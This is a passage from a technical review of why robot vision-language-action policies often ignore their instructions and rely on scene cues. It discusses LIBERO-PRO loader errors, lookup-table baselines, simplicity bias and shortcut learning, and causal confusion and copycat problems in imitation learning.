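In a small changed-goal test, Fei and colleagues asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in scenes that contained both, and changed the success condition to match. Success fell almost to zero, most sharply for OpenVLA-OFT, and the robots tended to go for the original item. This fits OpenVLA-OFT's 96% success rate under a wrong instruction, since a robot that keeps fetching the soup still succeeds when only the instruction changes, but fails when the success condition changes too.

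*LIBERO-PRO* applied the idea to all four suites. Its Task test changes the goal. On the public leaderboard, OpenVLA and π0 score 0.00 on this test in every suite, and π0.5 scores at most 0.01. These scores looked like strong evidence that such policies ignore a new instruction.

However, the policies may never have received the new request. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) explains why. Each LIBERO task has a definition file that holds the instruction and the condition for success. *LIBERO-PRO* changed both but kept the file's name, and the benchmark's loader takes the instruction from the name. The usual evaluation scripts then pass that instruction to the policy. In the kitchen example, the policy would receive "put the bowl in the drawer" but succeed only if the bowl ended up on the stove, so it would fail whether it followed its instruction or ignored it.

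The test of reworded instructions has the same fault. The usual scripts pass the policy the original wording, so the test only repeats the standard benchmark.

Singh and Kanjilal couldn't establish which instructions were used for each leaderboard entry. They cite a re-evaluation of π0.5 from a discussion thread on the project's code page. In it, π0.5 averaged 0.04 on the Task test with the instruction from the file name and 0.26 with the new instruction. Its overall benchmark score with the file-name instruction nearly matched the one on the leaderboard. Chen, Hou and colleagues also corrected the loader in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) and got almost the same results.

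| Suite | π0.5 on the leaderboard | Re-evaluation with the new instruction | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1% | 53% | 53.0% |
| Object | 1% | 10% | 11.0% |
| Goal | 0% | 22% | 21.2% |
| Long | 1% | 18% | 17.0% |
| Average | 1% | 26% | 25.6% |

So π0.5, at least, does much worse when someone asks for something new, but it does not fail completely. It completes about a quarter of the changed tasks, compared with well over 90% of the standard ones. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which scored 51.4% on Spatial and about 10% on each of the other suites.

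Impossible tasks can't explain the 11% on Object, because Singh and Kanjilal's policy, trained on rearranged and reworded LIBERO demonstrations, completed 96% of the same test. Ignoring the instruction can't fully explain it either, because π0.5 behaves very differently on Object when given a wrong instruction. Part of the gap may come from policies reaching for where an object used to be, or from difficulty grasping an object they rarely had to pick up in that position. Chen and colleagues found that in many of their failed episodes, the policy repeated a familiar task, sometimes one from a different scene or request. A low changed-goal score shows that the robot didn't do as asked, but someone has to watch the episodes to find out why.

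The results for reworded instructions are more favourable to π0.5. When the policy did receive the new wording, it scored 0.96, the same as before the correction. It did not show the collapse under minimal rewording that Li and colleagues cite *LIBERO-PRO* as reporting.

*LIBERO-PRO*'s experiment with a meaningless string of letters may have the same fault. If the testers put the string into the definition file and used the standard loader, the policy never received it. The general point doesn't depend on that experiment, because OpenVLA-OFT's score on Object under a wrong instruction also shows a policy ignoring its instruction. The fault doesn't affect the benchmark's position tests either, since they swap objects but keep the instruction. On those tests, the leaderboard lists scores of zero for OpenVLA and π0 on all four suites, and an average of 0.21 for π0.5. Those failures support the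 claim that policies memorise movements, but they are little evidence of whether policies use their instructions.

Evaluation software can go wrong in other ways without warning. Li and colleagues first measured base OpenVLA at 30.0% on Spatial instead of the published 84.7%, because a modified software library had changed how the model processed its prompt. The robot's movements looked plausible, and Li and colleagues noticed the error only because they had a published score to compare with. The first run of a changed-goal test has no published score to check against, so logging the exact string that reaches the policy is worthwhile.

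### A lookup table that scores 91.7%

A policy that clearly depends on its instruction may still use very little of the instruction's meaning. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a robot controller that looks up old demonstrations instead of learning a policy. Its memory holds every other frame of 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, about 137,000 entries, each stored with the movements that came next.

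At each step, the controller compares the camera images, the arm's position, the instruction, the time since the start and the recent past with those of every entry. Ready-made networks turn the images and the instruction into lists of numbers, so that similar images or sentences get similar numbers. The controller picks the 13 closest entries, at most one from each demonstration, and blends their movements, giving more weight to the closer ones.

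This lookup controller completed 91.7% of LIBERO's tasks, compared with 97.7% for π0.5. The public versions of π0 and SmolVLA did worse than the lookup controller. A controller can therefore score high on LIBERO without any learned rule for turning instructions into movements.

The lookup does use its instruction. When Grachev and colleagues removed the instruction from the comparison, average success fell to 64.6%. Most of the loss came from Goal, where success dropped from 97.6% to 8.8%. Spatial and Long lost about ten points each, and Object went from 99.8% to 99.6%. The 64.6% is a useful reference point because it is the success rate from matching scenes alone. Lian and colleagues' policy trained on images does a little better, averaging 71.4%.

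The lookup uses the instruction only to find recordings with similar instructions. On Goal, it would still score as a good instruction follower on most of the measures above, because it succeeds with the right instruction and fails without it. It also reached 82.4% success on a sample of *LIBERO-Plus* tasks, with a smaller drop than any of the nine VLAs that Grachev and colleagues tested. Those tasks mostly keep the original goal and the path to it, so an old recording still works.

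Changed goals would be much harder for the lookup, because it can only blend recorded movements. The VLAs may be doing something similar on LIBERO. Grachev and colleagues could compare the movements of eight VLAs, and the output of five was closer to the lookup's predictions than new human demonstrations were. This is only suggestive, because the layout hardly varies between demonstrations of the same task, so good movements can't differ much from the recorded ones.

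### Sensitivity at particular steps

All these tests give one result per episode, but the instruction matters more at some steps than at others. Dong and colleagues compared the network's internal activity at each step under an English instruction with its activity under a translation. The differences were concentrated at certain steps, and for a given task these were much the same in all nine languages.

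They also measured sensitivity without changing the instruction. At each step they calculated gradients, which show how much the predicted movement would change if part of the input changed slightly. They then took the ratio

r = average gradient for the instruction's tokens / average gradient for the image's tokens

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Steps with a high ratio tended to be those where the translations made the most difference to the network's activity. When Dong and colleagues corrected the network's activity only at such steps, success with translated instructions improved substantially, which suggests that these steps matter for the outcome.

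This pattern is expected, because the arm's movement soon reveals the task. If a tester swaps the instruction at a random moment and the next movement doesn't change, the tester may have picked a step where even a policy that follows instructions would move the same way.

The ratio is an imperfect measure of how much a policy uses its instruction. It can rise because the policy has become less sensitive to the image rather than more sensitive to the words. It also measures only the response to tiny changes in the input, so it may not predict how the policy responds to a larger change, such as replacing "drawer" with "stove". Differences in internal activity are even weaker evidence, as Jiang and colleagues' probes showed.

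Success rates can also miss an effect that is there. In Li and colleagues' tests on Spatial, Object and Long, paraphrasing the instruction measurably changed OpenVLA-OFT's movements, but the robot almost always recovered and finished the task. Its actions therefore depended on the words to some degree.

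## When scene and instruction carry the same information, which does the network use?

When every scene in the demonstrations has its own instruction, the training loss doesn't determine which of the two a network will use, and trained networks differ, as OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT did on LIBERO Object. Researchers have proposed several reasons why networks so often use the scene. The scene may be easier to learn from than the instruction, robot data may contain too little variety in language, or training on movements may damage the language understanding the policy inherited from its vision-language model.

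### Networks learn the easy feature first

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures with a handwritten digit in one half and a photograph in the other. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class, but all four networks they tried used only the digit. Randomising the photographs had no effect on the networks' answers, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

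This preference for the simplest feature, called simplicity bias, can lower accuracy. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time and several complex ones predicted it every time. The networks learned the complex features perfectly when the simple one was missing, but when it was present they used only that feature, and their accuracy stayed at about 95%.

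*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of training examples in which it points to the right label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. When the circle was much larger, the network relied too heavily on its colour, even if the square's colour was the better predictor. In simpler synthetic data, linear models showed little bias towards the more available feature, and the bias grew with network depth.

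By that standard, a kitchen looks more available than an instruction, because the layout and camera angle affect most of the image. But researchers have no agreed way to compare the two, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that they still lack a common definition of a simple feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measuring availability by how closely a feature matches the patterns a given network learns fastest. A VLA also starts from a language model that already distinguishes "milk" from "butter", which makes the instruction more available than it would be to an untrained network. Simplicity bias therefore gives a reason to expect that a network will favour one source, but isn't enough to predict which one.

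*Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains why the slower feature may never catch up. With log loss, the size of the correction from each training example is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network already gives to the right answer. Once the scene alone has raised q from 0.5 to 0.99, the correction is 50 times smaller, which leaves almost nothing to teach the network to use the instruction. The formal proof covers a simplified network with two features and two classes. *Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) similarly proposes that networks with several kinds of input rely mainly on the kind they learn from fastest.

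A few exceptions in the data keep some of the pressure on. Take the kitchen with 95 drawer demonstrations and five stove demonstrations. For an undecided policy, the total push towards using the instruction is 100 × 0.5 = 50. After the policy has learned to expect the drawer 95% of the time, the push is

95 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.5

The training signal for using the instruction is now about a fifth of its original strength, and half of what remains comes from the five stove demonstrations. The policy can still learn to use its instruction, but more slowly, and a developer may stop training before it does.

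### Few words, or few choices?

In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) counted the instructions in several robot datasets, including RT-1, Bridge and Language Table, which are common sources of training data for VLAs. ALFRED, whose designers paid more attention to language, serves as a comparison.

| Dataset | Instructions | Distinct instructions | Distinct words |
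|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
| Bridge | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 |

Wanna and colleagues also found that many objects appear with only a few verbs. In RT-1, the robot often picks up a banana but never moves one to another place. They suggest that a model which has learned only certain actions for certain objects may eventually ignore the command, but they examined only the text and didn't train any policies to test this.

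More varied wording wouldn't by itself make instructions more informative. A thousand paraphrases of "put the bowl in the drawer" add no information if that is the only task ever requested in that kitchen. Xu and colleagues estimated how much the scene reveals about the instruction by training a classifier to guess the instruction from a random frame. The frame left very little uncertainty about the instruction in LIBERO, and much more in their own pick-and-place dataset. When the scene reveals the task, a network can ignore the instruction, but that doesn't explain why it would rely on the scene instead.

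### Does training on movements erase language?

Fang and colleagues suggest that robot training may weaken the language abilities of the original vision-language model, because the training includes little practice in connecting words with images. *APT* gives a more specific account, in which an untrained action expert learns visual shortcuts and sends back gradients that damage the vision-language model.

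The untrained action expert seems to matter more than the gradients it sends back. In the pick-and-place tests in *APT*, blocking those gradients barely changed success with unfamiliar objects (58%, up from 56%) and lowered success with unfamiliar containers from 66% to 40%. Training the action expert on images and movements first, and then letting the gradients through, raised the two figures to 84% and 92%. But the scenes in these tests didn't reveal the task, so the results show how well the policies handle new requests, not which cue a network uses when the scene and the instruction agree.

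Evidence from the networks' internal activity is mixed. Jiang and colleagues' probes recovered the requested object's name about equally well before and after fine-tuning. This is a weak test of understanding, because the probes used the network's activity at the words of the instruction, which include the object's name. Comparing π0.5's internal states across scenes is more informative. Before fine-tuning, the states for the same requested object were similar across scenes. Afterwards, the states in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene, and the object's name accounted for less of the variation.

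*Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports a harder test, which checked whether an object's name still directed the network's attention to the object after it was moved. It did in π0.5 and in PaliGemma, the vision-language model underneath the π policies. π0 had lost this link during general robot training, before any fine-tuning on LIBERO. So training on movements can erode the connection between words and objects, but doesn't always.

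Keeping the connection is not enough either. π0.5 still usually reached for the object's old location, and by a strict count it reached the moved object in only 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the image part of the network from reading the instruction reduced that count to zero, while instead blocking the action part from reading the instruction directly raised it to 64. The network was already using information about the object's position, but a learned response tied to the same words usually outweighed it.

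### Two tasks, two camera angles

Most comparisons between VLAs mix differences in design with differences in training data. Gerigk and colleagues at the University of Toronto kept the demonstrations the same. They took two tasks from LIBERO Spatial, in which the robot has to pick up a particular bowl, and gave each task its own camera viewpoint. They then gave the policy the instruction for one task and the viewpoint of the other. They recorded a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the target bowl of the task paired with that viewpoint.

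The table shows averages over three training runs with the largest difference between the viewpoints. MiniVLA is a small VLA that outputs actions as tokens, and SmolVLM1 is an earlier version of SmolVLA's vision-language model.

| Policy | Success, usual pairing | Success, crossed pairing | Shortcut rate, crossed pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| SmolVLA, action expert starting from random weights | 34% | 4% | 17% |
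| SmolVLA with SmolVLM1 | 37% | 4% | 45% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |

Gerigk and colleagues also built versions of SmolVLA on PaliGemma and Qwen2.5-VL. Both learned the shortcut, and the PaliGemma version was the most prone to it. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark scores of the vision-language models they tried, so choosing a stronger model does not prevent the problem.

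SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of zero, meaning it never went for the wrong bowl, but it completed only 10% of the crossed tasks, compared with 62% of the usual ones. The viewpoint evidently still affected how the arm moved, even though it didn't determine which bowl the arm went to.

The study's other two experiments used a task of placing a cube on the left or right mat, where the background revealed the correct side. SmolVLA again had a shortcut rate of zero, but the rate was 100% when its action expert started from random weights. The two policies had the same design, vision-language model and demonstrations, and differed only in whether the action expert had already been trained on other robot tasks. This is strong evidence that such pretraining can determine whether a policy takes the shortcut.

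On a real robot, the colour of a cup indicated whether it belonged on the left or the right. SmolVLA followed this visual cue in none of the 40 crossed trials. When the left-hand demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background, it followed the visual cues in 27.5% of crossed trials, and the rate for the SmolVLM1 version rose from 17.5% to 100%. The cup's colour already indicated the side, so the towel added no information and only made the cue more conspicuous. The increase is what one would expect if availability matters, though each figure comes from a single training run.

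### Where the cue enters

To look for shortcuts without running the robot, Gerigk and colleagues defined a quantity they call the action margin. Let h be the network's final internal state for the action, averaged over its action tokens, when it receives a crossed pair. Let c_task be the average state for the normal pair with the same instruction, and c_cue the average state for the normal pair with the same viewpoint. Then

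action margin = ( ‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖ ) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two states. The margin is +1 if the crossed state coincides with the state for the viewpoint's task, −1 if it coincides with the state for the instructed task, and zero if it is equally far from both.

They calculated it at the first moment of each episode for seven models and three sizes of viewpoint difference. Across these 21 combinations, a higher margin tended to go with a higher shortcut rate. Kendall's tau was 0.83, which means that, ties aside, the two measures rank about nine in ten pairs of combinations in the same order. Each model appears three times, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent points would be, but the margin looks useful for spotting policies likely to take a shortcut.

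They then used attention knockout to find where the shortcut arises. One layer at a time, they blocked the action tokens from reading one source of information, such as the image or the instruction, and measured how the margin changed. If blocking a source lowered the margin, that source had been pushing the action towards the viewpoint's task.

In the early layers, the image pushed the action towards the task associated with the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction pulled the action back towards the requested task in later layers, so a policy can be influenced by the misleading cue and still choose the right bowl. In the models that took shortcuts, the instruction's later effect was weak or pushed the action away from the requested task. Gerigk and colleagues used this finding to design task scrubbing, a change to the training loss that makes the visual cue less reliable.

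The knockout measures the effect on the margin, not on the robot's behaviour, and the published curves cover only three models. The curves fit the behavioural results but don't explain why SmolVLA's later layers had learned the correction.

### A weak instruction against a strong habit

World action models are robot policies that learn to predict future video along with actions, usually starting from a video-generation model. They have the same trouble with instructions. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied three of these models. They first fine-tuned one, OpenWAM, on demonstrations that paired the same starting scene with different instructions, and its success rate in new scenes rose from 11.05% to 47.76%.

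They used a linear probe on the model before and after this training to classify each small image patch as showing the requested object or another candidate. Averaged over the network, the probe's accuracy was 51.5% before the training and 77.5% after it, where guessing would give 50%. This helps explain the near-perfect probes in Jiang and colleagues' study, because a network can encode the word "butter" while encoding only faintly which object in the picture is the butter.

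Ji and colleagues suggest that two signals compete over which object to pick up. Suppose that a robot always fetched the milk in a certain scene. In their model, the network's state for each object is the sum of its appearance v, a habit signal P if it is the usual object, and an instruction signal I if it is the requested one:

| Patches that show | Someone asks for butter | Someone asks for milk |
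|---|---|---|
| Butter | v_butter + I | v_butter |
| Milk | v_milk + P | v_milk + P + I |

Subtracting the milk row from the butter row gives U + I when someone asks for butter and U − I when someone asks for milk, where U = v_butter − v_milk − P. Half the difference between these two results is I, and half their sum is U. P can't be separated from the objects' appearance.

This suggests two ways to change the robot's choice without training. One is to add a large multiple of I to the butter patches. The other is to move the habit from the milk to the butter by adding a multiple of U's direction to the milk patches and subtracting it from the butter patches. Ji and colleagues tried both on OpenWAM, using the picking tasks from LIBERO-CF, a benchmark from Fang and colleagues that pairs familiar scenes with new requests.

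| OpenWAM | Gripper reached the requested object | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| Stronger instruction signal | 80.0% | 53.0% |
| Habit moved to the requested object | 84.0% | 50.8% |

The policy could evidently perform many of the new tasks already, since neither edit taught it any movements. The evidence for the competition itself is good but not conclusive, because the instruction signal had to be multiplied by 32, which may push the network into states it never reached in training. Both edits also act on the patches that show the requested object, so applying them requires knowing where it is, which makes them better suited to diagnosis than to running a robot.

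For practical use, Ji and colleagues propose linear decodability supervision. During training, small linear classifiers read the network's internal states and have to mark the requested object in the image. The extra training examples pair existing images with new requests and an outline of the right object, but need no new demonstrations. To succeed, a classifier with weights w must favour the butter when someone asks for butter, and the milk when someone asks for milk:

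w · (U + I) > 0 and w · (U − I) < 0

Together these require w · I to exceed the absolute value of w · U, which the network can achieve by strengthening I. It seems to have done so, since in one layer of OpenWAM the average instruction signal grew from 3.4 to 14.1, while U shrank only from 26.1 to 22.9 and both kept roughly the same direction. The classifiers are no longer needed after training.

| Model | New request completed, before and after | Old task done instead, before and after | Standard LIBERO, before and after |
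|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1%, 65.1% | 80.9%, 11.4% | 94.0%, 89.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5%, 74.6% | 60.5%, 12.3% | 96.0%, 96.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3%, 29.8% | 48.1%, 28.9% | 89.0%, 88.2% |

Most of the scenes in this test also appeared in the extra training. In scenes left out of that training, OpenWAM completed 49.6% of the new requests and InternW0-Δ completed 67.7%. In a test on a real robot, the demonstrations showed only a red button being pressed. With the extra training, all three models pressed the green or blue button on request in ten out of ten trials. Without it, two of them never did, and InternW0-Δ did so in four trials.

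### How much the demonstrations decide

The demonstrations determine whether a shortcut fits the data and affect how likely a policy is to learn it, as with the blue towel, but they don't alone determine whether it does. In the cube-placing task, changing the action expert's starting weights raised the shortcut rate from zero to 100% with the same demonstrations. Those weights came from earlier robot data, so data other than the demonstrations still had a large influence.

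Chance also affects which source the network uses. Across three runs on the camera task, the shortcut rate for the SmolVLA variant whose action expert started from random weights averaged 17%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Since no rate can be below zero, one run must have taken the shortcut in about half of its crossed episodes and the other two almost never. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about how prone a design is to shortcuts.

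SmolVLA does not always follow instructions better than π0. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested versions of both models trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, asking for a different object in a familiar scene. SmolVLA went to where the scene's usual object stood, whereas π0 used the instruction to choose where to go. This is the reverse of what happened with the two cameras.

Demonstrations can remove the ambiguity if they show people doing different things in the same scene, because the policy can't fit them by recognising the scene alone. When OpenWAM learned from such data, it completed over four times as many requests in new scenes, but it still failed at more than half. The policy still had to connect the words to the right object and carry out the movement.

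## Is ignoring instructions a case of causal confusion?

An imitator suffers from causal confusion if it relies on something that correlates with the expert's action but doesn't cause it. A robot that goes to the drawer because of the kitchen it sees, regardless of the instruction, fits that description. But most research on causal confusion is about a different failure, in which a policy repeats its own recent behaviour, so the explanations and remedies apply only partly to ignored instructions.

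### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked out. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking for a while, so the network with the light in its input can predict the recordings well by braking whenever the light is on. On the road, that network fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes. The other network drives better despite having less information, because it had to learn to brake in response to pedestrians.

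In the causal graph for this example, an arrow runs from the pedestrian to the driver's action, but none runs from the light to the action. The light and the action still correlate because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. The correlation also holds in held-out recordings, since the expert is driving there too. It no longer holds once the network drives, because the network's own actions now switch the light on and off. If someone intervened and switched the light on by hand, the expert would drive as before. In causal notation, do(light on) denotes this intervention, as opposed to observing that the light is on.

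De Haan and colleagues tested the idea by giving some imitation policies the previous action as an extra input in several simple control tasks. The tasks included MountainCar, where a weak car has to get up a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the video game Pong, where they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, the policies that saw the previous action played worse than the others even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

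De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained a policy to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of the car's recent path.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

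Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. It can't normally be below 1, so these figures are probably its logarithm. The policy with history predicted the expert better but did worse on all three driving measures. The spread in interventions and collisions is wide, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

### Choosing between causal graphs

If an observation consists of n separate variables, each of them either causes the expert's action or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training one network to cover them all. A list G of ones and zeros marks which variables the policy may use. For each training example they draw G at random, set the excluded variables to zero, and give the network the result along with G itself:

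π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the observation, and ⊙ multiplies it by G, variable by variable. After training, choosing a G makes the network act as a policy that uses only the variables included in G.

The demonstrations aren't enough to identify the right G, because a policy that uses the brake light also fits them. The experimenters therefore intervene in one of two ways. If an expert is available, they run the policies and ask the expert what to do in the states where the policies disagree most. Otherwise, they run the policy for a particular G and record its total reward. In both cases, they fit a linear model that weights each variable by how much it improves the score, then keep the G that the model rates highest. In Pong, 30 variables allow more than a billion graphs, but the linear model needs only 30 weights and an intercept.

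Using rewards, this method found the correct graph for MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. In Pong, it made the policy perform as well as one that had never seen the symbol. Expert queries didn't work in the video games. The method also needs causes and mere correlates to be in separate variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's variables together, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with reward-based intervention and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

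### Repeating the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that the misleading correlate in all of de Haan and colleagues' experiments was the previous action. They call this form of causal confusion the copycat problem. In a recording of a car that waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green, a policy that always repeats the previous action predicts every step correctly except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. If that policy controlled the car, the car would never leave the light.

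Wen and colleagues expect the problem when an expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer them from its observation history. They trained policies on pairs of successive observations in six simulated robot tasks, then measured how well a small network could predict each action from the nine before it. The policies' actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks, and in Hopper the prediction error was about an eighth as large. Some policies for a running robot never started to move. Still, in five of the six tasks, policies given two observations earned more reward than policies given one, though usually far less than the expert.

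Their remedy hides the previous action from the part of the network that chooses the next one. One network compresses the observations into a code, and a second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from that code. The first network is trained to make that prediction fail. Hiding the previous action completely would also remove useful information, because the previous action resembles the correct next one. So the adversary also receives the next action as input, and the code has to hide only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. Combined with a penalty on the amount of information in the code, this method raised the reward in Hopper from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

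The adversary worked less well with camera images. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang et al., 2022) instead splits the network in two. A memory network takes the history as input and learns to predict only the change in action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The policy network takes the current image and the memory network's features, and outputs the action. No gradients flow from the policy network back into the memory network, so training can't turn the memory into a channel for the previous action.

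They compared several remedies in the driving simulator CARLA, hiding the car's speed from every policy. The table shows successful episodes in dense traffic in the training town, averaged over three policies for each method.

| Method | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Current image only | 13.1 |
| Image history | 34.1 |
| History, with past images randomly dropped in training | 35.6 |
| History, with Wen and colleagues' adversary | 31.2 |
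| History, with more weight on steps where the action changes | 41.9 |
| History, with 150,000 extra expert labels (DAgger) | 42.7 |
| History, with the split network | 52.0 |

DAgger is a standard method that runs the learned policy, collects expert labels for the states it reaches, and retrains on them. The split network outperformed DAgger without any new labels. Here, too, history helped even without a remedy, presumably because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving.

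Chuang and colleagues then took moments when the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going. They replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, so the car appeared to have been standing still. The ordinary history policy chose to stop in 40.88% of these cases, compared with 16.18% for the split network. This test resembles giving a robot a wrong instruction, because it changes one input while the current scene stays the same.

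### Is this a causal problem at all?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that these failures aren't causal. A confounder is a variable that influences both an input and the action. In de Haan and colleagues' graph, the confounder is the previous observation and action, but nothing is hidden in their experiments. Behaviour cloning would therefore recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every relevant situation. A large enough set of recordings would include many moments when the driver starts to brake while the brake light is still off, and a policy that copied the light would get all of them wrong.

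Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to covariate shift, a difference between the inputs a policy gets in use and those it got in training. Here the policy's own actions cause the shift. If a driving policy brakes by mistake, its next inputs include the recent braking, which leads it to brake again. A policy that errs on a fraction ε of steps can make up to T²ε extra errors over T steps. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is up to 10 extra errors, compared with 0.1 if errors didn't compound.

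On this view, the fix depends on what the network can represent and which states the expert visited. If the network can represent the expert's policy, more data is enough. If it can't, but the expert visited every state that the policy will reach, Spencer and colleagues show that a simulator and the existing recordings are enough to correct for the shift. If the expert never visited some of those states, someone has to ask the expert what to do in them.

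De Haan and colleagues' results are compatible with this account, since more demonstrations closed the gap in some of their tasks. Recent work on robot arms by Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) also supports it. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, they trained close to 200 diffusion policies, which generate movements by gradually removing noise. With little data, longer histories lowered success on two of three tasks that don't need memory, but the drop mostly disappeared with four times as much data and a suitable architecture. The researchers note that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to such policies.

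### Confounding that more data can't remove

Spencer and colleagues accept that a truly hidden confounder would do harm even with unlimited data. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a small example to show that such confounding and covariate shift are separate problems.

An expert chooses between two routes. The exposed route succeeds only in calm weather, while the sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. Nobody can observe the wind, which blows a quarter of the time during the recordings. Both routes therefore succeed equally often, and the expert takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered route two times in three. The imitator can't see which way the expert is facing, but it has a compass that shows the expert's direction correctly in calm weather and reversed in wind.

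In the recordings, the expert takes the sheltered route six times out of seven when the compass points to it, and the exposed route three times out of five when the compass points there. So the best single guess is always to go where the compass points. The weather then changes so that the wind blows three quarters of the time.

| Policy | Success in the original weather | Success in the new weather |
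|---|---|---|
| Expert | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Follows the compass | 68.8% | 39.6% |
| Ignores the compass and matches the expert's mix of routes | 75.0% | 58.3% |

There is only one decision, so errors can't compound, and every combination of inputs and actions occurs in the data. Following the compass gives the best prediction for each individual reading, so giving some readings more weight in training can't change the best prediction. Tagor and colleagues prove that a class of methods for covariate shift would return the same compass-following policy.

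They also tested the two problems together, on a simulated ant-like robot crossing a maze in a hidden wind. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the robot never reached the goal once the wind changed. Leaving out the compass raised success to 77.9% in a medium-sized maze, close to the expert's 87.6%. In a large maze, success was only 39.8%, against the expert's 55.9%, because removing the confounding did not stop small errors from compounding and taking the robot away from the demonstrated path. The method also requires someone to know the causal graph in advance.

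This shows that Spencer and colleagues' explanation has limits, which they had acknowledged. It doesn't refute what they wrote about the brake light, where the driver and the network see the same things.

### The instruction is a cause

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) separates two questions that apply well to instructions. The causal question is how the expert's action would change if someone intervened on the situation. In the kitchen example, a demonstrator told to put the bowl on the stove would clearly put it there. The deployment question is how the learned policy would behave in circumstances unlike its training data. Given the same instruction, the policy may go to the drawer instead.

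The instruction is a cause of the expert's action, while the task cue is a proxy for the instruction. The two correlate because whoever planned the recordings paired each scene with a request. If an annotator wrote the instruction after watching the recording, the instruction describes the action rather than causing it, but it still states the goal that caused the action.

A policy that uses the proxy in place of the instruction is causally confused in de Haan and colleagues' broad sense. This doesn't imply a hidden confounder, since the policy receives both the scene and the instruction. The data lack coverage, because nobody ever asked for the stove in that kitchen. Spencer and colleagues argue that enough data would fix the problem, but they assume the coverage that is missing here.

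De Haan and colleagues' remedy would help with some cues. It could stop the policy from using a background colour that indicates whether a cube belongs on the left or right mat, provided that someone tests the policy with mismatched colours. It would help much less in the kitchen, where the positions of the drawer and the bowl affect how the demonstrator moves. The correct causal graph includes those positions as well as the instruction, and a policy with access to all three can still ignore the instruction.

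### Halfway through a turn

Ignoring instructions overlaps with the copycat problem when a policy's recent motion reveals what it was told to do. Suppose a car is told to turn left. As it enters the junction, its motion doesn't yet show whether it will turn left or drive straight on, so the command matters. A second later, the wheels are turned and the view is rotating, so the policy can predict the next steering movement from the last one, and the command adds almost nothing.

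A recorded turn has many frames from the middle of the turn and few from its start. A policy that repeats its last movement predicts the right action in nearly all of them, which leaves little training signal for the command. At the next junction, that policy goes straight even if the command is to turn, because it was already going straight. It has used its recent motion both as a record of its previous action and as a cue to the task.

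Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, found both problems in a simulated drone that had to fly through forests to a series of waypoints, which serve as the instructions. On held-out recordings, the policy's typical error was 0.02 metres per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Replacing the drone's last velocity command typically changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the waypoint or the camera image changed it by 0.01.

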